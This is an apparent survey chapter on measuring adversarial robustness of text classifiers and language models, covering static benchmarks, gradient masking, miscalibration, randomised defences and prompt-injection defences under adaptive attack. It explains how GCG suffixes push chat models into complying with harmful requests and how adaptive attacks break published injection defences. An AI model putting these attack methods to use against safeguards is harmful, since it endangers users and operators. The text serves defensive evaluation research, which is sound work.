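*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, the best-known static benchmark for text. It has 4,978 test examples for five language tasks, drawn from 14 attack methods that range from typing errors and synonyms to distracting sentences and questions written by people. For the automatic attacks that needed filtering, the team attacked BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas, and kept only examples that fooled all three. The team also limited word-level attacks to changing 15% of the words and had people check the labels. The test set is secret, so researchers upload their models to a server for scoring.

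RoBERTa averaged 91.4 on the ordinary tasks and 50.2 on AdvGLUE. The best model, DeBERTa, scored 60.9 on AdvGLUE. AdvGLUE selects examples that have already fooled similar models, so a low score partly reflects that selection, and the scores are not equivalent to accuracy under attack as TextDefender uses the term.

The selection also reveals a weakness of static evaluation. The team tested a RoBERTa with a different random seed from the ones it had attacked. This model averaged 56.5% accuracy on the TextFooler examples, although each of them had fooled both the earlier RoBERTa and the ensemble. A defence could therefore seem to stop many old examples simply because it involved training a new model. It should be compared with an undefended model that has also been retrained.

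By that comparison, the defences helped little on AdvGLUE. SMART, which trains a model to give stable predictions when its input changes slightly, raised RoBERTa's average to 53.7 but lowered BERT's from 33.7 to 30.3. FreeLB's average was almost the same as plain RoBERTa's. InfoBERT's was lower, at 46.0, although in TextDefender it had raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 19.1% to 31.8%. These results show that a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to another with different models and tasks.

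*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) introduces a static benchmark for detectors, which try to flag altered texts instead of classifying them correctly. It combines four attacks, four datasets and four models. The team generated the altered texts beforehand because generating them can take up to 44 hours for 5,000 IMDB reviews. The benchmark also fixes two ways of choosing the ordinary texts to mix with them, a choice that varied across earlier studies. The ordinary texts can come from the same originals as the altered ones or from different originals.

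The team's own detector, RDE, learns where BERT's internal representations of ordinary texts usually lie and flags texts that fall far outside that region. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random adversarial text as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. RDE had the best AUC in 29 of 30 tests. The main competing detector, FGWS, looks for rare words. For BERT on IMDB, FGWS had an AUC of 90.8% against PWWS, which often inserts such words, but only 70.9% against BAE. RDE had an AUC of 95.2% against PWWS and 96.9% against BAE.

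Detectors with similar AUCs can perform very differently in use. On short film reviews attacked by PWWS, FGWS and RDE had almost equal AUCs for BERT, at 86.7% and 86.6%. When each was allowed to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary texts, FGWS caught 79.9% of the adversarial ones and RDE caught 54.3%.

The main tests included only successful attacks, whereas a deployed detector would also receive failed ones. The attacks were also not adapted to the detector, and Yoo and colleagues found that RDE became less accurate when the attacker knew how it worked.

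### Several scores for one model

A benchmark can also describe the weaknesses of a single model instead of ranking defences. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) argue that developers usually pick an attack by intuition and learn little from the score. Their toolkit, RobTest, tests a model against eight kinds of change: typing errors, lookalike characters, misspellings that sound right, synonyms, words that fit the context, word forms, sentence structure and added distractions.

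RobTest measures both average-case and worst-case robustness. For each text and each level of change, it generates at least 100 altered versions. The average score is the share of these versions that the model classifies correctly. The worst-case score counts a text as correct only if the model classifies every version correctly. RobTest can either make changes by fixed rules or use the model's confidence scores to choose which words to alter.

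To allow for invalid examples, RobTest gives more weight to small changes. If $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ are the scores from the largest degree of change to the smallest, the final score is $V_n$, where

$$V_1 = \theta_1, \qquad V_t = \tfrac{1}{2}V_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_t$$

The smallest degree of change therefore accounts for half of the final score. Chen and colleagues found that people mostly rated heavily changed texts as less valid, and that the degree of change predicted validity better than sentence similarity, grammar or perplexity.

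The choice of measure has a very large effect. The table shows results for RoBERTa on short film reviews with typing errors. Without any changes, the model's accuracy was 95.3%.

| Method | Measure | Smallest degree of change | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules | Average | 90.1 | 82.7 |
| Fixed rules | Worst case | 35.5 | 21.4 |
| Confidence scores | Average | 71.7 | 63.8 |
| Confidence scores | Worst case | 66.3 | 49.8 |

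A developer could report the same model's resistance to typing errors as 82.7 or 21.4. The first score is closer to what an ordinary user's occasional typos would test, while the second is closer to what an attacker who keeps trying would test.

The attack that used more information was more effective on average but less effective in the worst case. Chen and colleagues think it explored fewer possibilities because it concentrated on a few important words. A developer who ran only this more sophisticated attack would have greatly overestimated worst-case robustness.

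### Shared toolkits

Toolkits standardise the code and let researchers choose the test. TextAttack is the most common one for classifiers. Goyal and colleagues describe another, OpenAttack, which has 15 attacks on characters, words and sentences, supports Chinese, and can run several attacks in parallel. These toolkits remain in use. For example, *ZeroGAR* (2026), a benchmark for models that classify linked documents and other networks, tests subtle word changes with TextAttack's versions of TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and HotFlip.

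Sharing code matters because small errors can change the results. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) provides 12 attacks on chat models, and a companion package provides 13 automatic judges of whether an answer is harmful. One of the attacks, GCG, adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and adjusts it until the model complies. Some token sequences can't come from any typed text, because the model's software would split the same characters into different tokens. Earlier toolkits checked only the added string and missed problems where it joined the rest of the prompt. *AdversariaLLM*'s check found extra impossible sequences in 94% of GCG runs. Together with other corrections to token handling, it raised the measured success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, data and attack.

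Many toolkits introduce another error by processing prompts of different lengths together to save time, which can change the model's answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, the usual code gave the same answer as processing each prompt separately 19% of the time, compared with 71% for *AdversariaLLM*'s code.

*AdversariaLLM* also records queries, running time and computation, and measures the effort of finding a prompt separately from that of sampling answers to it. Some attacks spend nearly all their effort on one of these, so a single budget could favour the wrong attack. The toolkit also includes harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look safe. But it assumes that any defence is part of the model, and doesn't yet directly support defences placed around it.

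### What a fixed suite leaves out

A fixed suite of attacks tests every defence under the same conditions, but none of the attacks is adapted to a particular defence. A defence may therefore do well only because it interferes with a step that all the attacks share. TextDefender, for example, required ensembles to average their scores instead of voting. This kept the comparison fair, but the benchmark did not measure how robust a voting ensemble would be against an attack designed for it.

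Developers can also overfit a defence to a popular attack suite. Someone who tries many versions and keeps the one that does best against TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack may end up with a model that resists few other attacks.

A suite can also become too easy for newer systems. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that the classic text edits barely affected Jev, a model that makes decisions and estimates how confident it should be in them, so a high score on those edits would have revealed little about its weaknesses. The benchmark instead searches for misleading descriptions of the situation Jev has to judge, and tests whether Jev's confidence is still lower when its decisions are wrong.

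Leaving an attack out of a benchmark can make a chat model look much more robust than it is. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, presents a shared benchmark with standard settings, a public leaderboard and a collection of successful prompts. For Llama 2 7B with a filter that blocks high-perplexity text, the leaderboard lists a success rate of 1% for GCG and 0% for an attack that uses another language model to write its prompts. But the attack that Boreiko and colleagues adapted to a perplexity limit succeeded 62% of the time against the same model. The two filters and sets of requests differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is far too large to treat the leaderboard's 1% as a measure of the filter's robustness.

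## Adaptive evaluation and false signs of robustness

Evaluators have to study how a defence works and adapt the attack to it before they can tell whether the defence has removed adversarial examples or only made them harder to find.

### Three ways to test one defence

Suppose a developer retrains a BERT review classifier with a new random seed and rounds the confidence scores it reports to the nearest 10%. The rounding doesn't change any labels, so it can't remove a single adversarial example. An evaluator could test this defence in three ways:

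- A static evaluation reuses adversarial examples that an attack made earlier against an undefended model. Some will fail simply because retraining has slightly changed the model.
- A targeted evaluation runs an existing attack, such as TextFooler, directly on the defended model. If deleting a word lowers the confidence from 98% to 96%, the reported score is 100% both times. TextFooler therefore learns nothing about most words and chooses its replacements almost blindly.
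- An adaptive evaluation redesigns the attack around the defence. An evaluator who knows about the rounding could use a label-only attack, or read the unrounded scores from a copy of the model. If the defence included a detector, the attack would have to fool that too.

The static and targeted evaluations could both show an improvement even though the model is about as easy to fool as before. The adaptive evaluation should show almost no change.

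### Origins in image research

The rounding is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence hides or distorts the signal that guides an attack's search but does not remove the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine image defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, in some cases because they added randomness. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

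One of the seven defenses replaced the brightness of each pixel with a row of zeros and ones, which left attacks no smooth gradient to follow. Combined with adversarial training, it seemed to keep 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone. The original results already gave reason to doubt the 80% figure, because adversarial examples copied from another model had lowered accuracy to 67%, further than an attack with full access had.

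By 2020, nearly all new image defences came with some kind of adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still defeated 13 of them using only known techniques. The designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

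### What a failed attack assumes

The inference "the attack failed, so the model is robust" depends on three premises that evaluators often leave unstated. Each has its own check.

| Premise | Check | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The search signal was informative | Run attacks that don't use the signal, such as label-only attacks, random search or examples copied from another model | They succeed where the original attack failed |
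| The search ran long enough | Raise the query budget and try a more thorough search | The success rate keeps rising |
| The attack covered the allowed changes | Add the other kinds of change that the constraints permit, and try every combination on short texts | The model fails on texts that had seemed safe |

Evaluators should check that the signal guiding an attack's search is useful before they interpret the curve of success rate against budget. The curve can level off as the budget grows either because the search has found nearly all the attacks that work or because its signal is useless.

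Evaluators can also test the whole search by removing the constraints. An attacker who can replace every word can turn a positive review into any negative one, so the success rate should approach 100%. If it doesn't, the search is at fault. This check needs an attack that can use any word, because TextFooler's list of 50 neighbours for each word might not contain the replacements needed.

The attacks needed for full coverage depend on the claim. DNE has low accuracy under TextBugger, which changes characters as well as words. This is a serious problem for a developer who claims robustness to small edits in general, but less serious for one who claims robustness only to synonyms.

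Passing these checks does not prove the premises. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of gradient masking, including random search succeeding where gradient-based attacks fail, and warned that the list might not catch every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers began treating the list as sufficient anyway, although some masked defences pass it.

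### How extreme confidence hides adversarial examples

The clearest demonstration of false robustness in text models is *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), in which Raina, Tan and colleagues made a classifier look three times as robust without changing any of its weights.

A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, $l_c$ for each label $c$. The softmax function then turns the logits into confidence scores that add up to 1:

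$$P(c \mid x; T) = \frac{\exp(l_c / T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i / T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Lowering it pushes the highest score towards 1, and raising it makes the scores more equal. The model predicts the label with the largest logit at any temperature, so a text that fools it at one temperature fools it at all of them.

When a classifier has two labels, the confidence scores that guide TextFooler depend only on the gap between the two logits. The table shows an invented example in which one word matters a lot and another hardly at all.

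| Text | Gap between logits | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full review | 4.0 | 98.2% | $1 - 4 \times 10^{-18}$ |
| Without the unimportant word | 3.8 | 97.8% | $1 - 3 \times 10^{-17}$ |
| Without the important word | 2.0 | 88.1% | $1 - 2 \times 10^{-9}$ |

The deletion test easily identifies the important word at the normal temperature. At 0.1, the differences are too small for the 32-bit numbers these models commonly use to represent. The largest such number below 1 is about 0.99999994, so all three scores round to exactly 1, and the two words look equally unimportant.

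For a task with two labels, this loss of precision is probably the main cause of the masking, because changing the temperature would not alter the order in which TextFooler ranks the words if the scores were exact. With three or more labels, changing the temperature can alter the order even with exact scores.

To check whether the ranking breaks down, Raina and colleagues compared TextFooler's word rankings for the same model at its normal temperature and at a very low one. The average rank correlation was only 0.29, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

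### The results before and after recalibration

The main experiments used DeBERTa, a variant of BERT, on one-sentence film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. The table gives accuracy under the TextFooler attack. The models all classified between 87% and 89% of the unaltered reviews correctly.

| Model | As served | After recalibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Same weights, very low temperature | 54.4% | 17.8% |
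| Same weights, very high temperature | 21.0% | 21.9% |
| Standard training with gradient normalisation | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| PGD training | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| PGD training with gradient normalisation | 58.0% | 17.7% |

Lowering the temperature raised the measured accuracy from 17.8% to 54.4%, but it could not have changed the true robustness, because the two versions of the model give every text the same label.

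The same illusion of robustness can arise by accident. PGD training, a form of embedding-space adversarial training, raised accuracy by only about two points, to 19.9%. With gradient normalisation, which rescales every training update to the same size, accuracy was 58.0%. Normalisation had made the models extremely confident. In standard training, it raised average confidence on unaltered reviews from 97.1% to 99.96%. One likely reason is that updates normally shrink as a model's errors shrink, while normalised updates keep pushing the logits apart. A developer who saw only the 58.0% could easily have credited the adversarial training for the gain.

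To recalibrate a model, the evaluator chooses the temperature that best fits the model's confidence to the correct labels of a separate set of ordinary texts. The attack then searches against the recalibrated copy, and the evaluator tests the resulting texts on the original model. After this step, PGD with normalisation fell from 58.0% to 17.7%, slightly below the model with standard training. Plain PGD stayed at 19.9%, so extreme confidence did not cause its small gain.

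Recalibration also failed to help against the model with a very high temperature, whose accuracy under attack stayed near 22%. Raina and colleagues had to search directly for the temperature that made an attack most effective, which lowered the accuracy to 17.8%. With another standard recalibration method, the same model appeared to keep 70.3% accuracy, so an evaluator who tried only that method would have judged the model more robust than before.

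Testing a model on adversarial examples copied from another model was also an incomplete check. The team tried this on a model trained with DDi-AT, a newer method that includes gradient normalisation. Under TextFooler, the model's accuracy was 56.5% when the attack ran on it directly and 52.5% on examples copied from the standard model. The lower accuracy on copied examples is a warning sign, but it reflected only a small part of the problem, since accuracy fell to 18.4% after recalibration.

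Masking can also mislead a developer who is choosing between versions of a defence. Of five DDi-AT settings that the team tested with the PWWS attack, the one with the highest accuracy before recalibration (61.1%) had the lowest afterwards (23.1%). The setting that did best afterwards (31.2%) had scored 40.1% before. Results for some settings varied widely between training runs, so the exact order is uncertain.

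The effect appeared in other models and datasets, though its size varied. On AG News, a very low temperature raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%. On a set of tweets labelled by emotion, accuracy rose from 5.8% to 16.6%. On the film reviews, accuracy rose less under the BAE attack, from 31.4% to 37.7%. The experiments covered BERT-style classifiers but not generative language models.

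Changing the temperature during training, instead of afterwards, can produce a real and useful gain in robustness, though one much smaller than the false gain. Training at a temperature of 200 makes the model learn logits that are further apart. For standard training with normalisation, this raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8% after recalibration and lowered clean accuracy by one point.

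### Static and adaptive results in current language models

Recent work on language models shows similar gaps between static and adaptive results. Much of it concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker places an instruction in a document, email or web page and succeeds if the model follows it. The attacker can write anything, so there is no original meaning to preserve. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report that adaptive attacks defeated most of 12 published defences against prompt injection and other manipulation of language models.

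Several papers from 2026 test the same defences against both static and adaptive attacks. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of training a model to ignore injected instructions. BCT trains the model to give the answer it would have given without the injection. ACT trains the model's internal representations to match those for the clean text. The static test used four fixed kinds of attack, while the adaptive test trained a separate attacking model against each defended one. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better.

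| Model | Static: BCT | Static: ACT | Adaptive: BCT | Adaptive: ACT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0% | 0.2% | 80.6% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.5% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 59.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 3.1% | 2.0% | 98.1% | 96.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 17.8% | 34.2% | 42.6% | 49.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.6% | 39.3% | 57.4% | 37.0% |

On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT was 12 points better than ACT in the static test but 20 points worse in the adaptive one. The adaptive test used only 108 examples, but the 95% confidence intervals for the two defences don't overlap. However, the model was less accurate on ordinary tasks with ACT (72.1%) than with BCT (86.0%).

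The static results also poorly predicted which models would resist adaptive attacks. The three models with static success rates below 4% all had adaptive rates of 59% or more, while the two with the highest static rates had lower adaptive rates. With only five models, this could be a coincidence.

Adaptation may not explain the whole jump between the two tests, because they are scored differently. The static figure is an average over the four attacks, but the adaptive figure counts an example as a failure if any of eight attempts succeeds. Eight attempts would raise the attack success rate even without adaptation. Comparisons between BCT and ACT within the same test don't have this problem.

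Attacks described as "adaptive" vary widely in strength. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested three defences on Qwen3.6-27B with a static suite, a "basic adaptive" attack and a much stronger one that trains an attacking model for each defence. The paper's own defence, also called SecOPD, gives the model separate feedback on each token of its answer. The other two, Meta-SecAlign and a form of reinforcement learning, use feedback on whole answers.

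| Defence | Static | Basic adaptive | Strong adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.0% | 2.3% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 0.2% | 9.0% |

The basic adaptive attack succeeded less often than the static suite against every defence. It adapts one known type of attack to the way Qwen models format their input, while the static suite succeeds if any of its six attacks works. A developer who ran only the basic attack could truthfully have reported an adaptive success rate of 5.5% against Meta-SecAlign, although the strong attack succeeded 94.0% of the time.

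Peng and colleagues trained the strong attack separately against each defence, but they used its published code and did not redesign it around SecOPD. Even this attack is therefore not strictly adaptive, and the 9.0% is closer to the result of a very thorough targeted evaluation.

Other studies found smaller gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing defences and recorded the most successful attack of each kind. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% in static tests to 41.8% in adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points. The static tests covered 420 cases, but the adaptive ones used 40 that the team had selected as vulnerable, so the selection probably explains part of the gap.

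*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports a defence that stopped 94% of attacks in a static test and 87% in an adaptive one. The same researcher designed the defence and reported both tests, so an independent attacker might find a larger gap.

Static attacks are still worth running because adaptive attacks are not always stronger. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks against each defence, achieved substantial success rates against most defences that had stopped a static attack. But in a few cases its attacks did worse than the static one, mainly against defences that were already weak. An evaluator should therefore run both and use the higher success rate for each defence. *AutoDojo* also shows why an undefended baseline is necessary. Its static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so even a defence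 that did nothing would have looked nearly perfect on that model.

### When is an evaluation adaptive enough?

A developer could object that adaptive evaluation has no fixed stopping point, because a critic can always say that a better attack would have broken the defence. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker needs only one successful method, while a defender has to show that none exists. The checklist that Carlini and colleagues published for evaluators doesn't provide a stopping point, since they describe its items as neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation.

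The objection is strongest when people use adaptive results to rank defences. If one team spent a week attacking its defence and another spent a year, the first defence may have the better score only because its team put less effort into attacking it. A static benchmark at least gives every defence the same test.

Adaptive evaluation has no natural stopping point, which is a reason to report the effort spent and to run the same strong attacks on every defence as well as the tailored ones. It doesn't justify relying on the static score, because the designers of a static test also stopped at an arbitrary point, and did so before they had seen the defence.

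Developers can also make claims that others could disprove. Athalye and colleagues recommend stating the accuracy, the permitted changes and the attacker's access, and releasing the code and the trained model. A claim such as "this classifier keeps 60% accuracy when an attacker who knows its weights replaces up to 10% of the words from this list" is specific, although testing can never fully confirm it. If the developer changes the defence, the old result no longer applies, and the new version needs a new adaptive attack.

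An evaluation can reasonably stop when the checks on all three premises find no warning signs and further effort no longer lowers the accuracy. A small computing budget is not a good reason to stop. Athalye and colleagues point out that taking ten seconds to break instead of one doesn't make a defence more robust. Nasr and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a defence that a cluster of ordinary processors could break in a day.

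Only a proof can rule out further successful attacks, and only for what it covers. Shkolnikov's system uses ordinary code to control which actions the model can trigger, with a proof that untrusted text cannot authorise one. That guarantee held throughout the adaptive test. The proof doesn't cover the text of the model's answers, where the defence's success rate fell from 94% to 87%.

A successful attack permanently shows that the version it broke is vulnerable, but a good robustness result is provisional unless it comes with a proof. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks may break SecOPD. Its 9.0% attack success rate is therefore a lower bound, which a better attack could raise.

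## Randomised defences under adaptive attack

A randomised defence adds randomness to the model's computation, so the same text can get slightly different scores each time. This can raise accuracy under attack in two ways. The randomness may undo the attack's change, for instance by hiding the word that caused the error, which makes the model more robust. It may also make the scores that guide the attack's search less reliable, which is a form of gradient masking and does not make the model more robust.

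### Three places to add randomness

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) randomises the words in a text. It gives each word a list of up to 100 related words, makes many copies of the text, replaces each word with a random choice from its list (which includes the word itself), and returns the label that most copies receive. If an attacker has changed "film" to "movie" and the two words have the same list, each possible copy is as likely as it would have been without the attack.

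RanMASK, the method in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (2021), blanks out random words instead. It also classifies many masked copies and combines the results. BERT learned to fill in blanks during its original training, so it can often cope with the missing words.

*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presents AdvFooler, a defence that adds a small amount of random noise to the model's internal representation of the text as it passes through the layers, without changing the text itself. The defender sets the noise level so that clean accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. AdvFooler needs no retraining and only one run per text. It processed the IMDB test set in 77 seconds, compared with 75 for plain BERT, 1,752 for RanMASK and 1,772 for SAFER.

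As the title of their paper suggests, Hoang and colleagues mainly want to confuse the attacker. TextFooler ranks words by how far the model's confidence falls when it deletes each one. If the true fall for a word is $I$, an attacker facing AdvFooler reads approximately

$$\tilde I = I + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with an average of zero. The noise in the reading grows with the noise the defender adds and with the model's sensitivity to it. In one news item, it moved the top rank from "Airlines" to "Yesterday", so an attack would have started with the wrong word.

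Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, had the same aim. They replaced 25% of the words during training and 30% when the model was in use, because they expected the extra randomness to confuse the attack more.

### Undoing a change or hiding it

Wang and colleagues, who built the "degree of anomaly" detector, tested random synonym replacement on short film-review texts in two ways. First, they attacked an undefended BERT and applied the replacement once to the finished adversarial texts. Then they applied it to every query during the attack. The table gives BERT's accuracy.

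| Attack | No defence | Replacement after the attack | Replacement during the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 36.2% | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 11.8% | 35.2% | 68.5% |

The middle column shows that randomness undoes some of the attacker's changes. It restored about 23 points of accuracy under each attack after the attacker had finished searching.

The 68.5% in the last column greatly overstates the defended model's robustness, because reused BERT-Attack examples had already brought its accuracy down to 35.2%. An attacker who queried the defended model did much worse than one who reused old examples without querying it. Most of the difference must come from the attack's failure to search well.

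### Votes and averaged scores

How a defence combines its copies' outputs can matter more than the randomness itself. Li and colleagues compared two methods on AG News. One averages the copies' raw scores. The other counts each copy's predicted label as a vote and reports the share of votes as the confidence. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler.

| Model | Averaged scores | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
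| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words masked | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words masked | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Undefended BERT kept 19.1%. With averaged scores, RanMASK at 5% masking was barely better than no defence, but with voting it appeared more than three times as robust.

Voting hides the changes in confidence that TextFooler uses to select words and substitutes. Suppose a model classifies all 100 copies of a news item as "sports", with an average confidence of 98%. Deleting an important word lowers the average to 90%, but every copy is still classified as "sports", so the vote stays at 100 to 0. TextFooler then can't rank the words by importance, and it skips any word for which no substitute lowers the vote share.

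This also explains why voting helped much less at 90% masking. Copies with so few visible words are more likely to disagree, so the vote changes more gradually, and the attack can use those changes to guide its search.

The voting and averaging versions of SAFER classify the same kind of copies of a text with the same network and have the same clean accuracy, 94.3%. They probably give most texts the same label, and if so, most texts that fool one would fool the other. An obvious adaptive attack would use the averaged scores from a copy of the model to search for texts that fool it, then submit those texts to the voting version. Li and colleagues did not try this, but they recommended that researchers use averaged scores to show that a defence works.

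Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) followed similar advice in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*. Their defence, RSMI, adds noise to hidden layers and masks words that strongly influence the prediction. They reported averaged scores as their main result because voting could give a false impression of robustness. Switching from averaging to voting raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler by 20.8 points on IMDB and 22.2 on AG News.

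Such choices may explain some of the wide spread in SAFER's published results. For a BERT model under TextFooler on IMDB, Moon and colleagues reported 23.8%, Li and colleagues 39.5%, Hoang and colleagues 50.5% and Bao and colleagues 88.1%. The studies also differed in their attack limits, so voting can't explain all of the spread. Still, any citation of a single figure for SAFER should state how the copies were combined.

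### Averaging out the noise

An attacker can respond to randomness by asking the same question several times. This method, called expectation over transformation, comes from attacks on image classifiers. If the defence applies a random change $t$ to the input $x$ before the model $f$ sees it, the attacker works with the average output:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(t_i(x))$$

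where $T$ is the distribution of possible changes and $k$ is the number of random draws. For images, Athalye and colleagues average the gradients over the draws and follow the result. A score-based text attack can average the confidence scores instead. If the noise in each score is independent, averaging $k$ of them divides its standard deviation by $\sqrt{k}$.

Wang and colleagues tested attacks that average five draws per query against their full defence, which randomises only the texts that its detector flags. On the one-sentence film reviews of MR, averaging lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 66.2% to 60.1%, still far above the undefended model's 16.9%. Across four datasets and two attacks, it lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 7.4 points.

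They gave three reasons why averaging works less well on text than on images:

- The search space is finite, because only so many combinations of synonyms exist.
- Text attacks try combinations of words instead of following a gradient.
- Randomness in text confuses the attack's feedback instead of its gradients, so averaging mainly filters out examples that don't survive the randomness. Few stable examples may remain to be found within a limited number of queries.

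The first reason is weak because the undefended model faces the same finite set of rewordings, and TextFooler fooled it on most texts. A finite set can also be enormous, as with the $10^{31}$ rewordings of a typical IMDB review.

Averaging can still be useful to the attacker, even though the second and third points are true of how these attacks work. TextFooler's deletion test serves much the same purpose as a gradient, because it ranks words by how much damage changing them would do. Noise makes that ranking less reliable, and averaging over enough draws should repair it. Five draws still leave 45% of the original noise, and reducing it to a tenth would take 100 draws.

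Moon and colleagues found direct evidence that averaging helps text attacks. They tested a model that masks one random word and averages its predictions over several masked copies, and they varied the number of copies. The attack succeeded 86.65% of the time with one copy and every time with 50. More copies should make a prediction steadier, so if masking had removed the adversarial examples, the extra copies should not have helped the attacker. They concluded that masking had mostly obscured the attacker's search for adversarial examples.

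The query limit matters just as much. Hoang and colleagues added averaging to two attacks on AdvFooler and ran them with the usual query budget, then with ten times as many queries. The table gives BERT's accuracy.

| Setting | TextFooler, AG News | TextBugger, AG News | TextBugger, IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 36.8% | 35.2% | 9.2% |
| AdvFooler, ordinary attack | 50.1% | 50.1% | 42.4% |
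| AdvFooler, averaging, same budget | 70.2% | 72.2% | 59.5% |
| AdvFooler, averaging, ten times the budget | 41.0% | 40.5% | 38.6% |

With the same query budget, averaging made every attack weaker, because the repeated queries used up the budget before the search was finished. With ten times the budget, about two thirds of AdvFooler's gain on AG News disappeared. The remaining gain of four or five points is close to the sampling error for tests on 1,000 texts. An evaluator who tested only the original budget could have concluded that AdvFooler was more robust to adaptive attacks than to ordinary ones.

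On IMDB, most of the gain remained. AdvFooler's noise may undo more changes in long reviews, or the larger budget may still have been too small for them. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but testing an even larger budget would help distinguish them.

Hoang and colleagues took these results as a sign that averaging is impractical, which is reasonable if the service limits queries. But for an average AG News item, ten times the usual budget is at most about 22,000 queries. These would cost roughly $11 to $22 at Li and Yang's prices, which a spammer might well pay.

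Both studies also kept the greedy search of the original attacks. Greedy search never returns to a word it has passed, so one misleading score can make it miss a good substitution. Beam search or a genetic algorithm can recover from such mistakes, but neither study combined averaging with a more thorough search.

The reused examples show that Wang and colleagues' adaptive attack, an averaging version of BERT-Attack, wasn't yet a strong test. On the short film-review texts, it left their full defence with 59.3% accuracy, while examples made against an undefended BERT left random synonym replacement with only 35.2%. The full defence adds a detector, but the detector probably wouldn't have helped much against the reused examples, because any adversarial text it misses goes to the classifier unchanged.

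### Transfer and label-only attacks

Attackers who have the model's parameters can also switch off the noise, search for adversarial text on the undefended model, and submit the result to the defended one. Hoang and colleagues tested this with HotFlip, a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose its changes. They ran each adversarial text through the defence five times and took the most common label.

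| Model | AG News | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended BERT | 37.7% | 59.3% |
| AdvFooler, noise on during the search | 60.8% | 84.4% |
| AdvFooler, noise off during the search | 48.3% | 77.3% |
| RanMASK, masking off during the search | 85.3% | 84.1% |

Ignoring AdvFooler's noise worked better than searching through it, as with the reused examples in Wang and colleagues' tests. Ignoring the noise cut AdvFooler's advantage over undefended BERT from 23 points to 11 on AG News, and from 25 to 18 on IMDB. The IMDB result is less informative because HotFlip is weak there, leaving undefended BERT with 59.3% accuracy, compared with 11.9% under TextFooler.

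RanMASK did much better on AG News. The gain may be real, because masking 90% of a text hides most of the attacker's changes. But RanMASK's network was trained on heavily masked texts, so its behaviour on complete texts may poorly predict how the defended model behaves. A stronger test would average gradients over many masked copies of each text.

Adding noise can help even against label-only attacks, which don't use confidence scores. Hoang and colleagues found that AdvFooler raised accuracy under one such attack from 58.3% to between 78.8% and 85.7%, depending on the noise level. The attack works back towards the original text until the label is about to change, so its final text lies close to the boundary between two labels, where a little noise can restore the correct answer. Noise can also produce a wrong label by chance during the search, which leads the attack to accept a text that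 usually fails to fool the model.

An attacker could simply request each label several times to reveal the accidental errors, and stop a few steps earlier to leave a safety margin. Hoang and colleagues repeated the queries when they scored the finished texts, but did not let the attack repeat them during its search. Their results also imply that the strongest noise lowered accuracy on unaltered texts from about 94% to 91%.

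### What smoothing certificates guarantee

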